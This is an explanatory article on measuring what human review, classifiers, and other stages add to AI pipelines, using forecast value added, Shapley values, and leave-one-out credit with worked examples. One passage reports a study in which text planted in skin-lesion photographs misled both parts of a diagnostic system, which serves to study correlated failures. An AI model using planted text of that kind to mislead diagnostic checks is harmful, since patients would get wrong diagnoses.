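# Measuring What Human Review and Filters Add to an AI Pipeline

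## What is being measured: pipelines, stages and baselines

Organisations that use AI models often run a model's output through automatic checks, have a person review it, or do both before it reaches a customer or a patient. Measurement is needed to show whether each check improves the result, and by how much, though the people who pay for it usually assume that it does.

A hospital might answer messages from its patient web portal in three steps. A language model drafts a reply. A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, blocks the draft if it looks unsafe. A clinician then edits a draft that passes, or writes a new reply, and sends it. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built an automatic error checker for the middle of such a pipeline at Stanford, where the model and the clinicians were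 already in place, and tested it on stored messages. What does the clinician's step add to the reply that the patient gets?

A *pipeline* is a sequence of steps that turns an input into a delivered output. Here the input is the patient's message, and the delivered output is the reply the hospital sends. Each step, such as the model, the classifier or the clinician, is a *stage*. A *filter* is a stage that passes or blocks an output without rewriting it, often using a classifier. In *human review*, a person accepts, rejects or edits an output before anyone uses it. A *baseline* is the system or output that a pipeline, or a pipeline with a given stage, is compared with.

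The *marginal contribution* of a stage is the change in a stated measure of quality when the stage joins a stated set of other stages. If v(S) is the measured quality of a pipeline made up of the stages in the set S, then the marginal contribution of stage i is

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

The clinician's contribution is the quality of the replies from all three stages together, minus the quality of those the hospital would have sent using only the model and the filter. This difference depends on the measure of quality and on the baseline, so both need to be stated. A clinician may contribute a great deal if the hospital measures clinical errors, but nothing if it measures how friendly the replies sound. The baseline matters because a clinician who works behind a good filter has fewer faulty drafts left to correct than one who sees everything the model writes.

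Human review takes time, and the law sometimes requires it. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) timed clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital. The median reply took 157 seconds when written from scratch and 153 seconds when the clinician kept a meaningful part of the model's draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, this requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists sorting job applicants' CVs and credit scoring among the high-risk uses.

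### Output quality, activity and contribution

Three quantities are easy to confuse: the quality of the final output, the activity of a stage (how much it blocks or edits), and the change in quality that the stage causes. To see how much they can differ, suppose that three hospitals each handle 1,000 draft replies and that no reply contains more than one error. Quality here means the share of sent replies without an error.

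| Hospital | Drafts with an error | Drafts edited | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Sent replies without an error | Clinicians' contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 600 | 50 | 10 | 96% | +4 points |
| B | 80 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 97% | +5 points |
| C | 300 | 600 | 210 | 10 | 90% | +20 points |

The clinicians at hospital A edit ten times as many drafts as those at hospital B but contribute slightly less, because most of their edits change text that wasn't wrong and a few make the draft worse. Hospital C sends the worst replies, yet its clinicians contribute by far the most because its model's drafts are so poor. Neither the number of edits nor the quality of the sent replies is enough to work out the last column.

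Real evaluations often measure only activity, which is the easiest of the three to record. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians started from the model's draft in 58% of 919 replies. In 43% of those cases the reply they sent matched at least a tenth of the draft's wording, and within that group the median word overlap was 86%. These figures describe how clinicians used the drafts, but not whether patients got better answers than the drafts would have given them. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues print one exchange in which a patient with a recent norovirus infection asked about sending in a stool sample. The draft advised waiting until three weeks had passed, while the clinician advised four and added that further cultures might follow. A word-overlap score can show that the text changed, but someone with medical knowledge has to compare the two versions to judge whether the advice improved.

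Edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into another) and message length are common measures in this field, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. Chen and colleagues reasonably call edit distance superficial. Changing "take two tablets" to "take one tablet" is a tiny edit that may matter a great deal, and a clinician may rewrite a whole message in her own style without changing anything of substance.

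Activity also depends on what arrives at the stage. Meta publishes counts of the posts it acts on, but warns on its *Content actioned* page against reading them as a measure of success. If spammers post the same malicious link 10 million times and Meta removes every copy, the count rises by 10 million, but the increase mostly reflects a crude attack that was easy to detect. Meta therefore also estimates how often people see violating content. This *prevalence metric* is closer to what users care about, but it measures the quality of the output and not the contribution of any stage, since prevalence would also fall if the spammers posted less.

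The Stanford messages are a subtler case. Clinicians used 132 of 1,570 drafts, and the automatic checker found 0.27 errors per draft among those they used, against 0.69 among those they discarded. It is reassuring that clinicians tended to build on the better drafts, but this shows only how they selected drafts. The used drafts also had slightly higher rates of some less obvious clinical faults, such as a missed need to escalate the patient's care, and these are the faults a reviewer would most need to catch. Measuring the clinicians' contribution requires scoring both the drafts and the replies they sent. Chen and colleagues scored only the drafts, so it is unknown whether the clinicians fixed these faults before sending.

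### Forecast value added

Business forecasters have a simple method for this problem. Companies that sell goods must estimate how much of each product they will sell, and the estimate usually goes through several steps. Software produces a statistical forecast from past sales, then managers review it and override the numbers they distrust. *FVA* (Gilliland, 2013) describes the method, called *forecast value added*, which uses subtraction to find out whether each step helps.

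For every product and every week, the company saves the statistical forecast, the final forecast after the override, and the actual sales once they are known. A hundred products over 52 weeks give 5,200 such records. The analyst adds a naive forecast, which usually just repeats the last observed figure. If a shop sold 80 units last week and sells 100 this week, the naive forecast for this week was 80, and it missed by 20%. The usual summary of such misses is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which averages their size over all n records and ignores their direction:

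MAPE = (100 / n) × Σ |actual − forecast| / actual

The analyst computes this error separately for each saved version of the forecast and then compares the versions. Other error measures would serve as well. Gilliland sets out the result as a "stairstep" table, with these illustrative numbers:

| Process step | Error (MAPE) | Value added against the naive forecast | Value added against the statistical forecast |
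|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 50% | | |
| Statistical forecast | 40% | 10 points | |
| Final forecast, after management override | 42% | 8 points | −2 points |

Value added is the error before a step minus the error after it, so a positive number means an improvement. The statistical model reduces the error from 50% to 40%, so its value added is 10 points. The managers' override then raises the error to 42%, so its value added is −2 points. A manager who compared only the final forecast with the naive one would see a gain of 8 points and might not realize that the forecast was better before the override. Gilliland notes that harmful overrides are not uncommon in practice.

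In *Changing the paradigm for business forecasting (Part 7 of 12)*, a later post on SAS's blog, Gilliland states the general principle, which is to compare the result of an activity with the result you would have had without it. Anne Robinson, a manager at Cisco, made the same point in her foreword to Gilliland's *The Business Forecasting Deal* (2010), describing the value of forecasting as "its relative contribution against doing nothing". The term "forecast value added" also has a narrower use. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets describe it as a common name for the accuracy gained when people adjust forecasts from a statistical method or an algorithm, which is very nearly human review of a model's output.

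Gilliland warns that when a company forecasts thousands of products, some differences in the table will be too small to matter or will have arisen by chance, so the company should check them before it changes anything. He is also willing to question whether a step should exist if its effect is negative or merely inconclusive. Requiring evidence that a step helps seems fair for a sales forecast, but it is less obviously fair for a safety check, where the errors that matter may be rare and an inconclusive result may only mean that the sample contained too few of them.

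### What forecasters have and AI pipelines often lack

The subtraction is easy in forecasting because the company saves every version, because the truth arrives later, and because a cheap baseline exists.

Of these, saved versions are the easiest for an AI pipeline to supply. Chen and colleagues obtained 146,681 sets of patient message, model draft and clinician reply from the Stanford hospital's records of about three months of ordinary work. Such comparisons are possible only if someone has chosen to keep the intermediate texts as well as the delivered ones. Filters add a further problem, because a blocked draft may leave no final version to score.

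Ground truth is harder to get for replies to patients than for sales forecasts. Once the week's sales are known, a company can score the naive, statistical and final forecasts against the same number, whichever one it published. There is no such number for a reply to a patient. Even if the hospital followed up every patient, it would learn only what happened after the reply it sent, not what would have happened after the unedited draft. So a person or a program has to judge the texts, and judges differ. On the same 100 Stanford drafts, a physician found at least one error in 57, an automatic checker in 43, and an improved checker that could consult similar past exchanges in 36. The team deliberately drew half the sample from drafts that an automatic check had flagged, so these are not error rates for drafts in general. Differences this large between judges could easily hide a reviewer's contribution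 of two or three percentage points.

Using the same judge to score drafts and sent replies helps only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors on both. The physician at Stanford found problems of clinical reasoning in 54 of the 100 drafts and problems of communication in 16, while the improved checker found 36 and 32. A hospital that relied on that checker to score both versions would probably underestimate how much its clinicians improve the clinical reasoning, and might overestimate how much they improve the communication.

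A naive forecast takes almost no effort to produce, and a company could run its business on one if it had to. Patient messaging has no equivalent, because last week's reply to another patient is useless as a reply to this one. The nearest candidates are the model's draft without review and the clinician's reply without a draft. Comparing the pipeline's replies with the unreviewed drafts measures what the clinician adds, though the Dutch hospital does not let staff send unreviewed drafts, so evaluators there could only score them unsent. Comparing the pipeline's replies with the clinician's unaided replies measures what the model adds, but producing that baseline takes about as much clinical time as running the whole pipeline.

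## How credit can be divided among stages that depend on one another

The obvious baseline for a pipeline's only check is the same pipeline without it. With two or more checks, an evaluator could remove one, several or all of them, and how much a check seems to add will often depend on which others remain.

Suppose a model writes 100 outputs, of which 20 are faulty. A filter alone catches 12 faults, a human reviewer alone catches 14, and together they catch 17. If v is quality, measured by the number of faults caught, then v(filter) = 12, v(reviewer) = 14, v(both) = 17, and v = 0 with neither. The model is present in every configuration because without it there would be nothing to check.

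Of the 20 faults, the filter catches 3 that the reviewer misses, the reviewer catches 5 that the filter misses, both catch 9, and both miss 3. Credit for the first 3 clearly belongs to the filter, and credit for the 5 to the reviewer. The 9 faults that both catch are harder to credit, because either stage would have caught them without the other.

### Four measures of one contribution

| Measure | Filter | Reviewer | Sum |
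|---|---|---|---|
| Added first | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Running order (filter, then reviewer) | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Shapley value | 7.5 | 9.5 | 17 |

The added-first measure compares using each stage alone with having no checks. The *leave-one-out contribution* is the quality that the full pipeline loses when one stage is removed. Removing the filter reduces the catches from 17 to 14, a loss of 3, and removing the reviewer reduces them to 12, a loss of 5. The running-order measure credits each stage with what it adds to the stages before it, as Gilliland's stairstep table does for sales forecasts. The *Shapley value* averages a stage's marginal contribution over every order in which the stages could join. The filter adds 12 if it joins first and 3 if it joins second, which averages 7.5. The reviewer adds 14 if it joins first and 5 if it joins second, which averages 9.5.

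The sums differ because the measures count the 9 shared catches differently. Added first counts them twice, and leave-one-out doesn't count them at all. Running order gives all 9 to whichever stage comes first. If the reviewer worked before the filter, the reviewer would get 14 and the filter 3, though the pipeline would still catch the same 17 faults. The Shapley value splits the 9 equally.

The *interaction* between two stages is their combined effect minus the sum of their separate effects. Here it is 17 − 12 − 14 = −9. The interaction is negative when stages overlap and positive when they depend on each other. For example, a program that only highlights doubtful passages catches nothing by itself, but it may help a reviewer catch more.

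A stage's contribution also depends on the stage it is paired with. In an early study of cancer-detection software, *Diagnostic performance of radiologists with and without different CAD systems for mammography*, two radiologists read breast X-rays alone and then with the same program as a second reader. Of 70 images of cancers, the first radiologist detected 58 alone and 66 with the program, while the second detected 50 alone and 61 with it. The program therefore added 8 detections for the first radiologist and 11 for the second, probably because the second had missed more cancers when reading alone.

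Which figure to use depends on the decision. Suppose each fault that reaches a user costs $50, and running the filter costs $200 per 100 outputs. A team with no checks that is deciding what to build first should use the added-first figures. The filter would save this team 12 × $50 = $600 per 100 outputs, well above its cost, though the reviewer would be a better choice if the two cost the same. A team that has both stages and is considering dropping one should use the leave-one-out figures. The filter saves this team only 3 × $50 = $150 per 100 outputs, which is less than it costs.

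Leave-one-out figures apply only to removing one stage at a time. A manager who saw figures of 3 for the filter and 5 for the reviewer and dropped both stages would lose 17 catches, not 8. If she dropped only the filter, she would have to measure the reviewer's leave-one-out contribution again, because it would have risen from 5 to 14.

Sharing a budget is a different task, because the shares have to add up to the total. If a company wanted to divide a $17,000 bonus between the engineers who maintain the filter and the reviewers, dividing it by Shapley value would give the engineers $7,500 and the reviewers $9,500. *Fair Division by Contribution* (2026) describes a research budget with five competing proposals, whose Shapley values sum to 1,310, the greatest total value the budget can produce. But if the participants can't compensate one another with money, there may be no allocation that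 gives each proposal exactly its Shapley value. The Shapley value is then a benchmark of fairness, and a funder who tries to come close to it may have to accept a lower total value.

### The Shapley formula and its axioms

Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, published his rule in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players achieves together. For a pipeline with a set N of n stages, the Shapley value of stage i is

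φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of stages that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of stages in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution defined earlier. The first is a weight. There are n! orders in which n stages could join, and the weight is the fraction of them in which exactly the stages in S come before i, as Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, explain. With two stages there are two orders, so each marginal contribution has a weight of one half.

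These are orders in which an evaluator adds stages to the comparison, and they may differ from the order in which the stages run. "The reviewer joins first" refers to a pipeline with a reviewer and no filter.

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions. The shares must add up to what the full pipeline achieves. Two interchangeable stages must get equal shares. A stage that never changes the result must get nothing. Shares must also add across measures. If a hospital divides credit for catching dosage errors and then for catching all other errors, each stage's two shares must sum to its share for catching errors of any kind.

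Leave-one-out and added-first both fail the first condition here, since their credits sum to 8 and 26. Running order fails the second condition, because if two filters were identical, the one that ran first would get 12 and the other would get nothing.

Although the Shapley value satisfies the axioms, it does not completely describe a pipeline. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that a single number per member can account for the value of every possible group only if the members never interact. In the example, the Shapley values of 7.5 and 9.5 add up to the right total for the full pipeline, but they are wrong for the filter alone, which catches 12, and for the reviewer alone, who catches 14. A complete account must include what each stage adds to each possible set of other stages, which for two stages takes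 four numbers: 12 and 3 for the filter, and 14 and 5 for the reviewer.

A full Shapley calculation requires measuring quality for every combination of stages, including the empty one. With n stages there are 2ⁿ combinations, or 4 for two stages, 16 for four and 1,024 for ten. Leave-one-out needs only n + 1 configurations, or 11 for ten stages. Running every combination is feasible for software, and one experiment described below ran all 16 combinations of its system's four modules. Human review is harder because half of the combinations include the reviewer. Each reading costs money, and a reviewer who has already seen a batch may remember where the faults were.

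### Overlap and correlated misses

The filter misses 8 of the 20 faults, a rate of 0.4, and the reviewer misses 6, a rate of 0.3. If their misses were independent, meaning that a miss by one made a miss by the other no more or less likely, then both would miss 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the faults. In the example they both miss 3 of 20, or 15%. The general formula is

P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(reviewer misses) + Cov(filter misses, reviewer misses)

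The last term is the covariance. To calculate it, score each stage 1 for a fault it misses and 0 for one it catches. Then take the average of the product of the two scores, and subtract the product of their averages. Here it is 0.15 − 0.12 = 0.03. That corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.13, yet it raises the number of faults that escape from 2.4 to 3, an increase of a quarter. (The figures in the example stand for long-run averages. In a real sample of 20 faults, nobody could distinguish 2.4 from 3.)

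The separate catch rates don't determine how many faults the reviewer and filter will catch together. If the filter caught only faults that the reviewer also caught, the two would catch 14. If it caught all 6 that the reviewer missed, they would catch all 20. The filter's leave-one-out contribution could therefore be anything from 0 to 6, even though its own catch rate is always 60%. A buyer who already has a reviewer can learn very little from a vendor's advertised catch rate about what the filter would add.

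Misses can be correlated even if neither stage influences the other, because some faults are hard for both to catch. Suppose 10 of the 20 faults are subtle and 10 are plain. The filter misses a subtle fault with probability 0.55 and a plain one with probability 0.25, which averages 0.4. The reviewer's probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.3. If the misses are independent within each group, both stages miss 0.55 × 0.5 = 27.5% of the subtle faults and 0.25 × 0.1 = 2.5% of the plain ones. Across all 20 faults, both miss an average of 15%, the same figure as in the example.

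Stages can also make the same mistakes because they share an input. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, examined a system that judges photographs of skin lesions in two ways: one part looks up similar images, and a vision-language model reasons about the picture. They planted misleading text in the photographs. When the system cropped each photograph to the lesion before searching, both parts gave the same wrong answer in 55% of cases. When it searched with the whole photograph, the figure was 35%, because shrinking the full image made the planted text too small for the search to read reliably. The only possible answers were cancer or not, so two wrong answers always agreed, and an alarm triggered by disagreement could not detect these failures. Because the attack was deliberate, we can infer little about ordinary photographs from these rates, but the experiment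 shows why two opinions based on the same picture should not be counted as independent.

It also shows that v(S) can depend on the order in which the stages run as well as on which stages are in S. Both versions used the same models and images and differed only in the order of cropping and searching. An evaluator who computes Shapley values for a pipeline like this one has to fix the running order first, and the results will hold only for that order.

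### Two layouts for a pair of checks

So far, either check could stop an output, so a fault escaped only if both missed it. The hospital pipeline works this way, with a clinician reviewing only the drafts that pass the filter. If the misses are independent, the share of faults that escape is the product of the two miss rates.

In a different layout, a company sends moderators only the posts that a classifier has flagged, and blocks only those that the moderators also reject. Moderators never see the faults that the classifier misses, so here the catch rates multiply. With the example's rates, the two checks together catch 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of faults, or 8.4 of 20, which is fewer than either check would catch alone.

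People choose this layout to avoid false alarms. Suppose each check wrongly flags 10% of the 80 sound outputs, and these mistakes are independent.

| Arrangement | Faults caught if misses are independent (of 20) | Faults caught with the example's overlap (of 20) | Sound outputs blocked (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Reviewer alone | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| Every output faces both checks; either can block it | 17.6 | 17 | 15.2 |
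| Reviewer sees only what the filter flags; both must object | 8.4 | 9 | 0.8 |

The same covariance of 0.03 has opposite effects in the two layouts. When either check can block, it reduces the catches from 17.6 to 17, because the checks tend to miss the same faults. When both must object, it raises the catches from 8.4 to 9, because the checks tend to catch the same faults. So a company that wants a second check to catch what the first one misses should choose one that makes different mistakes. If it wants the second check to confirm the first, it helps if both catch the same real faults, provided that they don't also share their false alarms.

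The reviewer's contribution also changes sign. Adding her to the filter gains 5 catches when either check can block, but loses 3 when she can only confirm or overrule the filter's flags, because she overrules it on 3 real faults. In the second arrangement, she also releases 7.2 sound outputs that the filter alone would have blocked, and the share of blocks that are justified rises from 60% to 92%. Counting only the faults caught would make her look harmful, even though she may be doing the job the company hired her for.

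Real systems often mix the two layouts. *A method for exploratory repeated-measures analysis applied to a breast-cancer screening study* (2012) describes the English breast-screening programme, in which two people read every X-ray. The programme recalls a woman for more tests if both readers find something suspicious. If they disagree, one common practice is to have a third reader decide. Both readers therefore check every image, but one reader's suspicion is not always enough for a recall. Several studies have found that two readers detect more cancers than one. The CADET II trial, covering 31,057 mammograms, tested whether one reader with detection software could match two readers, and found that this could be an alternative. That trial compared the software with a second reader, whereas the earlier study of two radiologists compared it with no second reader.

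### The assumption of fixed behaviour

An evaluator can fill in all four values of v with little effort by having the filter and the reviewer judge the same 100 outputs separately, then tallying which bad outputs each one caught. This calculation assumes that the remaining stages would behave the same way if one were missing. Every measure above depends on the same assumption when someone calculates the quality of a reduced pipeline without running it.

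The assumption is reasonable for a filter, which applies the same rule to a text whether or not a person will read it later. But a reviewer who knows that a filter has already screened the drafts may read them less carefully. Suppose she catches only 3 of the 8 faults that get past the filter, instead of the 5 suggested by the separate test. The pipeline then catches 15 faults instead of 17, and since she would have caught 14 on her own, the filter's leave-one-out contribution is 1, not 3. The assumption can also understate the filter's contribution. Without the filter she has more to read, and if she tires and catches only 11 faults, while the full pipeline still catches 17, the filter's contribution is 6. Tests that plant known errors, covered later, provide evidence that reviewers do change their effort.

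Running the reduced pipeline in practice avoids the assumption that behaviour stays fixed, but only if the trial lasts long enough for behaviour to change. If a hospital switches off its filter for two days, clinicians may keep habits that they would change over months without it. The trial then measures something closer to the fixed-behaviour effect.

Software stages can also respond to a removal, because when language models pass text to one another, taking one out changes what the others read. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, note that each rerun can rewrite the later context and prompt different responses, which adds random variation as well as cost. These effects are relevant if a hospital wants to know what will happen when it removes a stage, but they get in the way if it wants to know what the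 stage did in one particular case. As a compromise, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose replaying the original conversation up to the absent model's first turn, then letting the remaining models write new text, with a fixed baseline, such as an empty message, wherever the absent one would have spoken. The proposal is theoretical, and they leave testing to future work.

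There is also more than one way to define a stage's absence. Ben-Gal and Tong distinguish deleting a model from keeping it and averaging over the outputs it might have produced. In their example, a router, a program that chooses between two models' answers, delivers the first model's answer 80% of the time. If both answers are correct, deleting the first model still leaves users with an equally good answer, so its contribution under deletion is zero even though users usually see its work. Averaging instead compares the model's answer this time with its usual standard. This method works even for a pipeline that would break down if a stage were removed.

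### Shapley values for systems of language models

In the past two years, several groups have applied these measures to systems in which language models, usually called agents, each take a role in a shared task. Because every stage is software, an experimenter can run combinations that would be impractical with human reviewers.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, divided an agent into four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection on earlier mistakes. Each module used either the language model under test or Llama3-8b-instruct, a small and fairly weak model, and the team ran all 16 combinations on more than 1,500 tasks. No module was ever removed, so the Shapley value of "reflection" measures the gain from using a better model for reflection, not whether the agent needs a reflection step at all. The team reports that modules with high Shapley values consistently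 improved performance when combined. This seems plausible, but the 16 results already show which combination did best. The Shapley values would be more useful if they predicted the performance of other combinations, such as one model's planning with another model's reasoning.

Most groups look for a method that takes less computation. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents the credit rule in its training method, *SHARP*, as an approximation to the Shapley value. Each worker agent's credit is the score of the full system minus the score with that agent masked. This is the leave-one-out method, which in the example with the filter and the reviewer would give 3 and 5, while the Shapley values are 7.5 and 9.5.

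Feng and colleagues used the same shortcut, leave-one-out, and compared it with exact Shapley values for a pool of four models on four datasets, with four methods of collaboration. Over 64 observations, the two measures had a correlation of 0.66, but their rankings had a correlation of only 0.42. Feng and colleagues say the shortcut tracks the exact value closely, which seems generous if the goal is to find which model contributes most. Leave-one-out values were also lower than Shapley values in nearly every case, as they should be when models overlap, because the remaining models partly make up for the missing one.

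Their larger experiment covered five pools of models, twelve methods of collaboration and twelve datasets. They tested whether a model's score on its own predicts its leave-one-out contribution to a group. In 12 of 15 comparisons there was no statistically significant relationship, and in the other three it was weak, with a correlation of at most 0.29. This is stronger evidence for the point about the vendor's catch rate. With two stages, a better solo score always means a larger leave-one-out contribution. Working alone, the reviewer makes 2 more catches than the filter, and its figure in the leave-one-out column is also 2 higher. This need not hold with three or more stages, and it mostly didn't among the models that Feng and colleagues tested.

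Jiang and colleagues try to avoid reruns altogether. Their method uses a language model to trace which agent supplied each piece of the final answer, then divides the credit according to Shapley's axioms. On 50 medical questions with three agents, its ranking of the agents agreed with exact Shapley values better than leave-one-out did (a rank correlation of 0.81 against 0.58), and it used a seventh as many calls as the exact calculation. However, they designed that system so that the agents worked on separate parts of the problem without interacting. They had no exact values to compare with for systems with more complicated roles.

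An approach that needs even fewer resources is to ask a language model to predict how the system would perform without one agent. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, compared such predictions with real runs on a planning task set in the game Minecraft. The predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success when the system failed without the agent. More capable models were not reliably more accurate.

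### Should a fair division guide decisions?

An engineer usually wants to know what to change, and Shapley values may not tell her, even if they divide past credit fairly. Lu and colleagues provide the best test of this objection so far. They built systems of four to six agents for four benchmarks, covering Minecraft planning, office tasks, web research and programming, and compared leave-one-out with Shapley values as guides to what to change.

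For most purposes, it made little difference whether agents were ranked by leave-one-out or Shapley values. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.66 to 0.82, depending on the kind of change made to the agents. Removing or altering agents in the order each ranking suggested gave nearly the same results, while leave-one-out took 2.2 to 11.9 times less computation. Part of the agreement came from agents that the system could not run without, since any measure will rank those at the top. The rankings diverged when agents were redundant. In the office tasks, two agents had the same role, and adding the second brought no further gain. Leave-one-out gave most agents in these tasks a score near zero, and its correlation with the Shapley ranking fell to between 0.10 and 0.50.

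Matching the measurement to the planned change mattered more than the choice between Shapley values and leave-one-out. Lu and colleagues had to choose which agent's written instructions to improve. When they chose with an existing method, which computes Shapley values from removing agents, the system succeeded on 44.2% of tasks after the improvement. When they instead measured what each agent's new instructions would add, success rose to 49.1% using Shapley values and 48.0% using leave-one-out. Measuring the planned change therefore added about 4 to 5 percentage points, while averaging over all combinations of agents, as Shapley values do, added about 1. Removing an agent can do great harm even when rewriting its instructions would help little, because an indispensable agent may already have good instructions. The drawback of the better method is that someone must write new instructions for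 every agent before measuring which of them help.

The results also depended on the measure of quality. Lu and colleagues examined a medical consultation system by replacing the language model behind each agent. Replacing the "Specialist" agent's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the score for ethical reasoning by 0.06. Replacing the "Safety Reviewer" agent's model lowered both. Dividing credit for accuracy alone could not have shown that the Specialist was a weak point for ethics.

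The problem with redundant stages appears if the company installs a second, identical copy of the filter. The pipeline still catches 17 faults. Each copy has a Shapley value of 4.5, and the reviewer's falls from 9.5 to 8, although she works exactly as before. If the company pays by Shapley value, she now earns less because it bought a filter that catches nothing new. A manager might also conclude from the 4.5 that each copy is worth keeping, when the company could drop either one without missing any more faults. Leave-one-out correctly gives each copy zero, but if the manager dropped both for that reason, the pipeline would miss 3 more faults. To use either measure safely, the manager has to know that the two filters are copies of each other.

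The best argument for using the Shapley value as a guide is that an engineer may not know which other stages will be present. A company that sells a filter to many customers, some with reviewers and some without, might reasonably want to know the filter's average contribution. But the Shapley value's weights are unlikely to match the actual mix of customers. With two stages, it gives equal weight to the filter's contribution alone and its contribution alongside a reviewer. If nine in ten customers already had a reviewer, the filter's expected contribution would be 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 12 = 3.9 catches, about half its Shapley value of 7.5.

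A figure used to divide credit can be irrelevant to a particular organisation's decision. The Dutch hospital described earlier does not let staff send a draft that nobody has reviewed, so it would never run this filter alone. If it were considering the filter, the only relevant figure would be the 3 faults that the filter adds to the reviewer's 14, not the 12 that it catches alone.

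## Choosing a baseline for generative systems

Gilliland compares the naive sales forecast, which costs almost nothing, to a placebo because a forecasting process that can't beat the naive forecast on average is hard to justify. AI systems that write text, code or images usually have no such baseline, and the choice of a substitute can reverse the conclusion about whether human review helps.

Even forecasters have more than one naive model, and SAS's *Just how naive are you?* describes several. A random walk repeats the last observed value, while a seasonal random walk repeats the value from the same period last year. A moving average, which smooths out recent values, is slightly more sophisticated but still takes very little effort. Suppose a toy shop sold 100 units last week and 190 in the same week last year, and sells 200 this week. Its forecasting software predicted 180, an error of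 10%. The random walk missed by 50% and the seasonal random walk by 5%, so the software did 40 percentage points better than the random walk but 5 points worse than the seasonal one.

In a comment on the SAS post, a practitioner warns that the simplest naive models predict a new product's growth so poorly that almost any method would beat them, and managers might take the result as proof that the method is good. The commenter recommends a more realistic baseline, built only from data the company had when it made the forecast.

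Gilliland also distinguishes the baseline a company uses for comparison from the one it would adopt. If a shop sells 1,000 units in the last week of the year and 100 in the next, a supply chain that followed a random walk forecast would gear up and then immediately gear down. A company that wanted to scrap its forecasting process might do better to switch to a moving average, in which case it should also measure the process against the moving average.

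### Why generated output has no naive forecast

Like a reply to a patient, code or an illustration made for one request is rarely useful for the next. An empty file or a blank image takes no effort to produce, but nobody would accept it, so every working pipeline would beat it by a wide margin. That comparison would be as uninformative as testing a forecast for a fast-growing product against last week's sales.

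Editing tasks are an exception because the input is already a text, a program or a photograph. A system can return it unchanged, and it may be good enough to use. Machine translation researchers have used this baseline for a decade, with results described below.

For other tasks, evaluators have to choose among baselines that answer different questions.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
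|---|---|---|
| The same model's unreviewed output | How much does review improve these drafts? | It leaves out the cost of review |
| Equal-cost baseline | Would the money spent on review do more good elsewhere? | The answer depends on prices and on how well a program can choose among drafts |
| A person working unaided | Does the model's draft help the person? | It takes about as much labour as running the pipeline |
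| An older or smaller model | What did the newer or larger model add? | Both versions may be poor, or the older one may no longer be available |
| No output at all | Should the system run? | Someone has to decide how much harm a bad output does |
| The tools people already have | What can people do now that they couldn't do before? | The tools keep changing |

### Three verdicts on one reviewer

Suppose a company uses a model to draft reports and finds 70% of the raw drafts acceptable. If the model writes five drafts of each report and a program picks the one it rates highest, 79% are acceptable. If a person reviews a single draft from the model, 82% are acceptable, and if a person writes the report unaided, 84% are. Review therefore adds 12 points when the baseline is the raw draft and 3 points when it is the best of five, but the result is 2 points lower than when a person writes unaided.

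The three figures measure different things. The 12 points are how much the reviewer adds when she works with the model. The 3 points are the difference between two ways of improving a draft. The minus 2 measures the model's contribution, because a person works on the report in both cases and only the draft is new.

The best of five drafts is a fair baseline only if producing and selecting it costs as much as review. If a quick review costs 50 cents, four extra drafts at 10 cents each plus 10 cents for the selection program cost the same. But a short customer reply might cost a tenth of a cent to generate, so 50 cents would buy hundreds of drafts. In that case, comparing the reviewer with the best of five would unfairly favor her, provided that more drafts would help.

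Whether they would help depends on why drafts fail. If each of the five drafts failed independently with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one was acceptable would be

1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 99.8%

The selection program achieves only 79%, so it would often be rejecting acceptable drafts, and the company should improve the program before buying more drafts. But some reports may simply be harder than others. Suppose that for 60% of requests every draft is acceptable, for 20% no draft ever is, and for the remaining 20% each draft has an even chance. On average 70% of drafts are still acceptable, but a program that always picked an acceptable draft when there was one would achieve

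0.60 + 0.20 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 79.4%

In this case, the program is already close to perfect, and generating more drafts could not raise the figure above 80%. The hardest fifth of the requests would need a reviewer or a better model. To find out which explanation is right, the company can have someone judge all five drafts for a sample of requests.

It could also have the reviewer check the best of five drafts instead of a single one. None of the four percentages predicts how well that would work.

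The comparison with an unaided person should also account for time. Suppose it takes ten minutes to write a report and four minutes to review one written by a model. In an hour, the person can write 6 reports, of which about 5 are acceptable, or review 15, of which about 12 are. A company with a long backlog would accept a drop of 2 percentage points in the share of acceptable reports, but a law firm filing a few important documents might not. Trials covered later often use a stricter standard, under which a person and a model together must outperform the better of the two alone.

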